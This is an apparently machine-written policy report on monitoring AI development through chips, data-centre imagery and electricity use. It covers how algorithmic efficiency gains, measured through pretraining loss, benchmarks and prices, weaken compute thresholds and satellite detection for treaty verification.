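# Algorithmic progress and the limits of monitoring AI by counting chips

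## What hardware monitoring can see and how better methods escape it

In AI policy, hardware monitoring means judging how advanced an AI project is from its specialised chips, the buildings that house them, and the equipment that powers and cools them. Governments and treaty designers are interested in it because the most capable AI systems have so far come from developers with very large amounts of this hardware. Algorithmic progress, which can happen without any change to the hardware, is improvement in methods, data or software that gives the same capability for less calculation, or more capability for the same calculation.

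Rival states need timely warning for either an agreement to limit AI or a threat of sabotage to work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that such an agreement works only if each side expects to catch the other's violations. A threat to sabotage a dangerous project is of little use if the project succeeds before anyone notices it.

### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is an artificial neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and fixed rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The network predicts each next token, a program measures the error, and a second calculation runs backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error.

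Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Each arithmetic operation is one FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives a rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the backward step. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, the rule gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP. A more careful count gives 4.06×10^25, so the estimate is close enough for most purposes.

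Post-training comes next. The developer trains the network further on worked examples, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. Sastry and colleagues (2024) set out the basic case for monitoring hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and wrote that this stage typically needs much less compute than pretraining. A year later, Erben and colleagues warned that the stages had begun to blur together, as developers used models to generate training data for other models and put finished models through large additional rounds of training.

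Inference is the running of a trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. One answer takes very little computing, but serving millions of people takes a lot, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that most AI computing goes to inference. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single copy can then run on a handful. Training is therefore when a project is big enough for a monitor to notice. After training, the model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

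### Why chips became the thing to watch

The case for monitoring chips rests mostly on the fact that they are physical objects. Only one developer can use a chip at a time. An inspector can count chips and find their speed in the manufacturer's data sheet. Algorithms, data and trained models have none of these properties. Sastry and colleagues point out that once someone has published a method, others can copy it at almost no cost, and nobody can take it back.

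Very few firms can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the lithography machines that print their finest features, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An authority with access to those firms could follow each new chip from the factory to its destination. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they expect that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. One per cent of those million would be enough for a serious training run.

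Monitors can also look for heavy electricity use. One H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to Scher and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Several hundred thousand H100s draw as much as a small city, and the transmission lines that supply them are visible in publicly available satellite images.

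The research group Epoch AI publishes this kind of observation, and its *Methodology* explains the steps. Analysts look for a building with banks of fans outside it or on its roof, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the power that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so they can use this figure to estimate how much power the computers inside use, then divide by the power per chip to estimate the number of chips. They check the results against building permits and company statements. Epoch AI also estimates the cost of the computing equipment, at about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, even a small 10-megawatt site costs about $380 million.

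Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page shows how much detail is available about a Chinese site. It tracks a campus in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. In May 2026 the analysts judged that one building was operating because its structure was complete, its cooling fans showed the coloured smear that moving objects leave on satellite images, and cars were parked in front. By August, with another building running, they estimated the campus at 170 megawatts, $6.4 billion and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

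Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once estimated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook one kind of cooler for another. Its database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies should be able to do better than a public database.

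A large data centre is hard to miss if nobody is trying to hide it, but detection gets much harder as sites get smaller. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100s, or roughly 10 megawatts, needs large water-cooled equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The two researchers put the threshold for reliable detection at about 10,000 H100s, but concede that this figure rests on one open-source experiment, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below.

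Deliberate concealment weakens the claim further. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only with great difficulty. Disguising the data centers as ordinary industrial buildings would be easier, since deliveries and staff movements would look normal. A state could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a run on 100,000 chips spread over twenty sites of 5,000, each drawing only about 6 megawatts. They argue that a determined government would pay for this even if it cost 30% more than using a single site. They advise putting more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for the buildings, which seems right given the detection figures.

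### From a chip count to training compute

Suppose that the monitor has found the site and counted the chips correctly. The step from there to training compute is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, could perform at most 10^19 FLOP per second. That peak speed is close to the H100's in the number format most common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they achieve 40% of their peak, the cluster performs 4×10^18 FLOP per second, or about 3.5×10^25 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

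This is a realistic run. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8×10^25, came out slightly larger, and Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s.

An outsider can get the number of chips from imagery or sales records and the peak speed from a data sheet, but only the developer knows the share of peak speed achieved and the length of the run. Erben and colleagues give typical ranges of 20% to 60% for the share and two to four months for the run. For the 10,000 chips, these ranges allow anything from about 1×10^25 to 6×10^25 FLOP. A coarser number format would roughly double the peak speed and raise the upper figure further. Outsiders also can't tell whether the chips are training one large model, running experiments or serving customers, and Epoch AI often cannot establish even which company is using a site. The hardware therefore gives only an upper limit on training compute, which is useful as long as a given amount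 of compute produces a known amount of capability.

Suppose the developer now finds a method that reaches any given result with a third of the training compute, and uses it to train a model on the same 10,000 chips for the same 100 days. The chips still perform 3.5×10^25 FLOP, but the older method would have needed about 10^26 FLOP to produce an equally good model. The developer has imported no additional chips, and the cooling, electricity use and satellite images would be the same as for a run of the same size with the older method.

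Researchers call the result effective compute, which a newsletter post from Epoch AI defines as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. In the example it is 10^26 FLOP. The number is meaningful only relative to a stated older method. Multiplying by a single factor also assumes that the gain is the same for small and large runs, which the post calls an oversimplification.

The gap between the two figures matters most where a rule depends on one of them. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law or agreement applies, such as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act or 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order. The example run is above the European threshold and well below the American one. But if the older method was standard when the American drafters chose their threshold, the developer now has the kind of model they meant to cover, trained with about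 a third of the compute they specified.

### Three ways past a chip count

A better method can let a developer reach a known capability with less hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect, because it gives more actors access to capabilities that only the largest had before. The idea comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020), which made the same argument about the amount of data a model needs. After the threefold gain, the developer could match its older model with about 3,300 chips over 100 days, or with all 10,000 in a little over a month.

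Better methods can make a project harder to detect by reducing the number of chips it needs. Scher and Thiergart work through a case in which methods improve threefold each year, so a run that needs 10,000 H100s at the start needs only about 1,000 two years later. By the detection figures above, the project shrinks from a site that satellites can usually pick out to one that looks like a hospital's plant room. Smaller sites are also harder to find because there are more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Tracking individual chips from the factory holds up better, since a registered chip stays on the register however few of its kind a run requires, but it doesn't cover chips that left the factory before the register existed.

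The same hardware can also reach a new capability. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect, in which b stays fixed while p rises. A finer search would not help, because monitors may already have found the site and measured it correctly.

If every developer gets the same improvements, those with the most compute stay ahead and will usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability, so a government could watch the few largest developers and ignore the rest for a time. Erben and colleagues recommend something similar for compute thresholds, which they would use to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. This seems like sound advice on where to look, but it doesn't show when a new capability will arrive, because the leader's chips look the same the month before as the month after. The assumption of equal access is also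 least safe between rivals who keep their methods secret. A state with 10,000 chips and a private threefold gain can train the same model in the same time as a state with 30,000 chips and the older method, yet a ranking by hardware would put the first state far behind.

As long as methods improve at a steady pace, a watcher can correct for both effects by estimating the yearly gain and multiplying. A sudden discovery breaks the trend that this correction relies on. Suppose the watcher expects a threefold gain and so estimates the example run at 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. If the developer has in fact found a method worth a factor of thirty, the true figure is 10^27, and the estimate is ten times too low even though the watcher counted every chip correctly. Barnett considers an entirely new and far more efficient approach more speculative than continued ordinary progress, but thinks it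 could make training thresholds obsolete. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a partial precedent. Sastry and colleagues observe that its inventors worked in 2017 with about as much data and compute as had been available before. Counting their chips would therefore not have revealed the discovery.

A cautious watcher could leave a margin for surprises by treating every run as worth ten times what the trend suggests. This would cause false alarms, because an ordinary 10,000-chip site used only to answer customers' questions would look like a possible 10^27 FLOP project.

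## How fast methods improve and how this is estimated

To correct a chip count for better methods, a monitor needs to know how much less training compute the same result takes each year. Published central estimates of this yearly reduction range from about 3× to about 60×. In Anson Ho's February 2026 literature review for Epoch AI, the error bars around the estimates extended from 1.1× to 300×.

Some of this spread is noise from small datasets. The rest arises because researchers measure different things and call them all algorithmic progress. For monitoring, the most important distinction is between the catch-up rate and the frontier rate. The catch-up rate is how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls each year. The frontier rate is how fast better methods increase the effective compute of the most advanced developers.

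Researchers can observe catch-up fairly directly, when one developer reaches a capability with a certain amount of compute and another reaches it a year later with less. The frontier rate is harder to measure. To say that the methods of 2025 are ten times as efficient as those of 2023, researchers have to know how good a model would have been if it had been trained with the 2023 methods and ten times the compute. Usually nobody has trained that model, so they estimate its performance with scaling laws, which are equations fitted to existing models that predict how performance improves as models and datasets grow.

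### Estimates from pretraining loss

Most later work starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, for which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023. They collected data on over 400 language models from about 200 papers and 25 tests of their own. For 231 of these models, they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the pretraining loss on one of three standard collections of text. Researchers had used these collections for many years, so the scores of old and new models were comparable.

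They began with a scaling law from 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. Nothing in this equation changes with time, so Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

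effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A / (effective N)^α + B / (effective D)^β

A model from a later year therefore counts as if it had more parameters and data than it really had. The rates a and b determine how much more, and a computer finds the values that best fit the 231 models. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b and doubles every ln 2 / (a + b) years. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

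The central estimate was that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each on models they had left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

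From the same data, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. This single design change was equivalent to close to two years of average progress. A steady yearly rate therefore averages over at least one large jump.

The 3× estimate has several limitations. Developers adopted better methods and larger computers in the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000×, but no comparison within the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×. Ho and colleagues also could not distinguish the effect of better data from that of methods that make better use of the same data. They studied only pretraining, so the estimate excludes gains from reinforcement learning and everything else developers do afterwards.

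Parker Whitfill raised a further objection. Equations of this kind assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho conceded that the objection was potentially devastating. He also reported that a rerun on updated data left the central estimate at 3× but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

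### Estimates from benchmark scores

Pretraining loss on encyclopedia text is only distantly related to the capabilities that worry governments. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, are somewhat more closely related. But a benchmark hard enough to be informative one year is often too easy the next, so few cover a long period.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and others, gets round this by fitting scores from 38 benchmarks onto one scale of capability. Its model of progress is simpler than the earlier one:

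capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at several sizes. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. Their average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with unchanged methods would have needed to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year to get the same improvement.

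The weak point of the estimate is k, the slope of capability against compute. The estimate is 4× a year using the slope from the Llama 2 family alone and 20× using the slope from Llama 3.1. Capability rose more slowly with compute in the Llama 3.1 family, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to methods. The researchers were suspicious of this result but had no strong reason to discard it, so their full range runs from 1× to 50×. Their central estimate also rose, to 9×, when they tracked the models with the best methods for their size instead of the models with the highest scores.

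The 6× estimate leaves out distilled models, as far as they could be identified. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can greatly reduce the compute needed, but only after someone has trained the stronger model. Leaving these models out makes the estimate a better guide to the frontier rate but a worse guide to how soon others can follow.

### How fast others catch up

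*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of the well-known estimates. MIRI is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Scher also co-wrote the verification studies in the previous section. He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025, and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

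Scher estimated the catch-up rate separately at scores five points apart. For a score of 30, for example, he found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. He plotted the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the catch-up rate at that score. The median rate across scores was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the score levels he trusted more was 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

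These rates are easier to compare as halving times, meaning how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to fall by half. If that compute falls by a factor of r each year, the halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln r.

| Gain per year | Halving time | Compute needed one year after a 10^26 FLOP run, for the same result | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 3.3×10^25 FLOP | Ho and colleagues, rounded |
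| 16× | 3.0 months | 6.3×10^24 FLOP | MIRI, median |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 1.7×10^24 FLOP | MIRI, weighted average |

Many of the lines are based on very few models, which can make their slopes absurdly steep. At a score of 45, the slope is about 30,000× a year. xAI reached that score first with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a fall of more than 200 million times in a year. Both rates overstate how fast methods improved, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been working in parallel with xAI and already had more efficient methods, which appeared on the graph only when they released their models.

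One critic thought this problem affected the whole estimate. The critic argued that the developers of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers were bound to look impressive. In reply, Scher recalculated without either model. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the two models did not explain the result, but still thought the method unreliable, because slopes ranging from about 2× to 30,000× suggest that small choices of data matter too much.

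Scher and the critic disagreed less than this suggests. Scher's best guess, taking other evidence into account, was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Both then forecast how much the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall in the year to September 2026. Scher's central estimate was a factor of 20 and the critic's was about 13, although the critic thought any such measure would overstate true progress.

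Such estimates probably overstate progress somewhat. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. Scher checked his result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about an eleventh of the training compute, but it produced around seven times as much text on the benchmarks. Monitors have to account for this extra text if they want to know how many copies of a model a group could run, though not if they only care whether someone can train it.

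The critic's original point also survives in a weaker form, and it seems to me the more useful part of the exchange.

When a leading developer uses compute wastefully, a follower can match it with much less compute almost at once. Followers have fewer easy savings to find if the leader is already efficient. A single catch-up rate for the whole industry averages over both cases.

### Estimates from prices

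Another approach is to measure what it costs to run a model of a given quality. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the Internet Archive to recover price lists from April 2024 to October 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying its price per token by the number of tokens it used. Then they fitted an equation in which the logarithm of this cost depends on the model's score and the date. The date term shows how fast the cost of a fixed score falls.

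Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. Part of this fall came from cheaper chips and from sellers cutting their margins when competitors appeared, rather than from better methods. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no seller can charge much more than the cost of the computing. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3× a year.

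The data cover a short period and are uneven, with 93 models for a benchmark of graduate-level science questions but only 19 for one of software engineering. The rate at which costs fell also varied greatly with quality. Before the adjustments, it was 31× a year for the group with the highest science scores and 1.7× for the lowest.

The larger limitation for a hardware monitor is that these are inference costs. They help estimate how many copies of a dangerous model a fixed stock of chips could run. They are little help in estimating how many chips someone would need to train it, because a small model can be cheap to run even if its developer first had to train a very large one to teach it.

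### What the gains consist of

The price study and the 2024 study of pretraining both estimate about 3×, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× in 2025. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the three figures agree by coincidence, because each describes a different process.

On the pretraining figure, Byrnes relies on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a second paper led by Gundlach. It attributes 88% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. On prices, he accepts the 3× figure but thinks distillation explains most of it. A commenter objected that distillation should produce one jump and then stop. Byrnes answered that the teacher models keep improving. A smaller student distilled from a better teacher can reach the same score, so the price of that score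 keeps falling.

He suspects that Amodei's figure involves double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. The company buys more chips, the larger cluster spends more time passing data around, and the share drops to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring it back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5× gain from better methods. But a watcher who multiplies the new number of chips by the usual share of peak speed has already counted that gain, and would count it twice by including it in the yearly efficiency gain as well.

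Byrnes, who says he is no expert, guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 total less than 10×, or roughly 30% a year, excluding the transformer and the correction of one early mistake about model size. He first guessed 3× to 5×, but raised the figure after commenters objected. One of them listed about fifteen newer techniques that Gundlach's second paper had not tested. A co-author of that paper replied that it covered only the period up to 2023, and that the later techniques were probably important.

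As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model from 2026 that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, about 600× less. He suggests this could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from software that uses the hardware better, and 8× from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total. They imply that improvements other than cheaper hardware cut the cost about 100× over seven years, or a little under 2× a year, with better data contributing the most.

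An experiment from September 2026 measured the role of data more directly by training small models with different combinations of published model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scoring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a compute budget of 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 model design to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The datasets improved mostly through filtering. The 2019 dataset contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while the 2025 one drew on a far larger crawl of the web, from which a trained classifier had picked the pages most likely to help.

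Changing data and design together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, which is less than the 44× that comes from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. Even the combined rate is well below the usual 3× a year. One reason is that these models were small. Meta used almost four million times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B, and some model improvements exist mainly to keep runs of that size from failing. Small models may also benefit more from careful filtering, because they have less room to absorb useless text. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is therefore good evidence that data matter a great deal, but not a reliable estimate of the exact split between data and design in a frontier model.

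Ho came to a similar view in his review for Epoch AI. If methods improved 10× a year, those behind DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, would be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs are too similar for that to be plausible. He thinks that better data and gains that grow with the size of the training run explain much of the difference, but he isn't sure that even these are enough to account for all of it.

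### One number or several

Ho's best guess for progress across all training, including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Public evidence on post-training is especially limited because developers rarely disclose how much compute they spend on it.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined four estimates and got a much lower figure. He gave half the weight to the price study and a sixth each to the 2024 pretraining estimate, a similar estimate for image recognition, and the small part of Gundlach's pretraining gains that does not depend on the size of the run. The weighted average is about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. He favoured inference because he wanted to know how much work AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips. He notes that none of the four sources measures exactly what he needed.

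Over three years, improvement of 2.5× a year compounds to about 16×, and 10× a year compounds to 1,000×. A monitor who used the wrong one of these rates would misjudge a project's effective compute by a factor of more than 60, far more than any likely error in counting its chips.

All of these estimates also draw mainly on models released before 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before.

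### Which rate a monitor needs

A monitor needs the catch-up rate to judge how many other groups could soon repeat the leader's result. In the earlier example, a training run used 10,000 chips for 100 days. A year later, a follower training for the same 100 days would need about 3,300 chips to match it if the catch-up rate were 3× a year, 625 at 16×, and about 170 at 60×. All three sites would be too small for satellites to find reliably. A compute threshold meant to cover a fixed capability would become outdated at the same rate.

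To judge when the leader will reach something new, the monitor needs the frontier rate and the growth rate of the leader's own computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5× a year. Effective compute would then grow 15× a year with a frontier rate of 3×, or 50× with a rate of 10×. It would be a mistake to use a catch-up rate of 60× here, which would give 300×, because much of that rate consists of savings that only a follower can make.

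A follower knows that the result is possible, and often knows roughly how the leader achieved it. It can read published methods, hire people who have done the work, and train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Like most estimates of training compute, the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation helps much less in going beyond the best existing teacher. A frontier project has to train that teacher itself and needs enough chips to do so.

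A secret project cut off from the rest of the industry would probably progress more slowly than the published catch-up rates, but how much more slowly depends on what it had before it was cut off. It may lack access to the strongest commercial models, which their owners can withhold, and it may be unable to buy the specialised training data that leading developers now pay for. Surge AI, one supplier of such data, had revenue of over $1 billion in a year. A secret project would have to recruit its own experts to replace what such firms sell.

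An isolated project can still download an open-weight model and use it as a teacher indefinitely. It can also copy the public web and apply published filtering methods, which produced the whole 12.0× gain in the 2026 experiment. Isolation therefore does little to stop a group with little hardware from matching the best open-weight models. It matters much more above that level, where the only teacher models belong to rivals.

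## Why many efficiency gains appear only in large training runs

A project that copies a better method may not get its full benefit. The estimate that methods improve about 3× a year is based on the assumption that each improvement saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested that assumption and found that it does not hold for the inventions that mattered most. The gains from some inventions are scale-dependent, meaning they grow with the size of the run, so these inventions help a project with many chips far more than a project with few.

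The team set out to account for the 22,000× efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for 2012 to 2023. If that figure is right, the gains from the inventions of those years should multiply to roughly that much.

### What small experiments can account for

The team began with ablation experiments, in which researchers swap one component of a model for an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. Their model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a hundred thousand times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of marking token order, 1.87 for changing where the network rescales its internal numbers, and 1.67 for a newer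 optimizer, the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the parameters.

Multiplying such factors overstates the total. When the team reverted four components at once, the older model needed only 1.33× as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results predicted 3.55×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Their full comparison of a modern transformer with the kind of network that came before it gave 7.9× instead of the predicted 21.7×.

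For inventions they could not test, the team took rough estimates from other studies. They used 2× for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9× gives about 76×, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

### Two curves with different slopes

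The missing factor could come from an error in the 22,000× estimate or from inventions that look minor in small models. To test the second possibility, the team trained two kinds of network at sizes up to 29 million parameters. One was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for language models before 2017. It reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The other was the transformer, which compares each token directly with the earlier ones.

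In both cases the loss fell with training compute C along a curve of the same form:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

The 1.9 is the team's estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have. They fitted A and α to the results and got A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and A = 74.9 and α = 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components. If we subtract 1.9 from the loss and plot the result against compute on logarithmic axes, both curves become straight lines with slopes set by α. The transformer's line is steeper, so the horizontal distance between the lines, which represents the factor of compute the transformer saves, widens as the runs grow.

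Setting the two formulas equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with C FLOP. Dividing that by C gives the efficiency gain, roughly 0.000077 × C^0.328.

| Transformer's training compute | Loss it reaches | LSTM compute for the same loss | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 4.7 | 1.4×10^17 FLOP | 14× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 3.8 | 6.2×10^19 FLOP | 62× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 3.1 | 2.8×10^22 FLOP | 280× |
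| 10^22 FLOP | 2.7 | 1.3×10^25 FLOP | 1,300× |

Each hundredfold increase in the size of the run multiplies the gain by about 4.5. Only the top row is close to the sizes the team trained, and the other rows are extrapolated from the fitted lines.

The yearly rate of progress also depends on which older method the analyst compares with. Suppose a developer moves from training runs of 10^20 FLOP to runs of 10^22 without changing its method. Its efficiency gain over an LSTM rises from 280× to 1,300×, which looks like 4.5× of algorithmic progress, but there is no progress over the transformer it was already using. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1× a year. At that pace, the hundredfold increase would take a little over three years, and the unchanged method would appear to improve by about 1.6× a year. The team reports almost the same rate, 63% a year, for a series of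 ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers compared with LSTMs. When comparing the same series with ordinary transformers, the team treats its advantage as a constant 2×, which gives a growth rate of zero.

A monitor who applies the historical efficiency gain of 3× a year to a cluster that has stopped growing would therefore credit it with gains that other developers got by buying more chips.

### How firm the result is

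For a run of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the level the team uses for 2023, they reconstruct a total gain of 3,360×. This is the product of three factors: 352× from switching from the LSTM to the transformer, 3.7× from correcting how developers divided compute between parameters and data, and 2.6× from everything else in the reconstruction. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using a 100-fold increase in compute to train a model with about 29 times as many parameters on only 3.5 times as much data. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow about tenfold. The older rule wasted little compute in small runs but more in larger ones. By the team's formula, correcting it gave a gain of only 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP.

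A factor of 6.5, the gap between 3,360× and 22,000×, remains unexplained. The team suggests it might come from better data, better tokenizers or many small inventions. The gap may also be smaller than this, since Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) gives reasons to think the original estimate was too high.

The reconstruction's weakest point is how far it extrapolates. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls it heroic to extrapolate from experiments at these sizes across about five orders of magnitude, and points out that scale-dependence might itself change with scale. The total is also very sensitive to the slopes. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, and kept the curves matched to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.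 Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might do better than the fitted line. The 3,360× figure is therefore close to a guess. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total is more reliable, because it held in every version of the check.

Other studies at larger sizes also find efficiency gains that grow with compute. The team counted mixture-of-experts networks as a flat 2× gain, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that their advantage over ordinary networks grows with compute, and predicts that it can exceed 7× at 10^22 FLOP. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) add layers to a transformer partway through training, so that the model is deepest in the later stages, when they expect it to be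 learning more complicated patterns. This reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP. They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with 1.2×10^21 FLOP, eight times the compute of any run they had used to fit their scaling curve. The saving rose to 1.8×, in line with the curve's prediction.

Chen and colleagues project a saving of 2.7× at 10^25 FLOP. Between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, the projected saving would grow by a factor of only 1.7, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM in the table above would grow by a factor of about 44.

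### Gains that small projects can also collect

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to sort inventions by whether they need scale. They call an invention compute-independent if it helps about equally in small and large runs, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts in small runs but helps more in larger ones. To test the distinction, they trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. A 2× gain in their results means the modified model reached the ordinary model's final loss in half as many steps.

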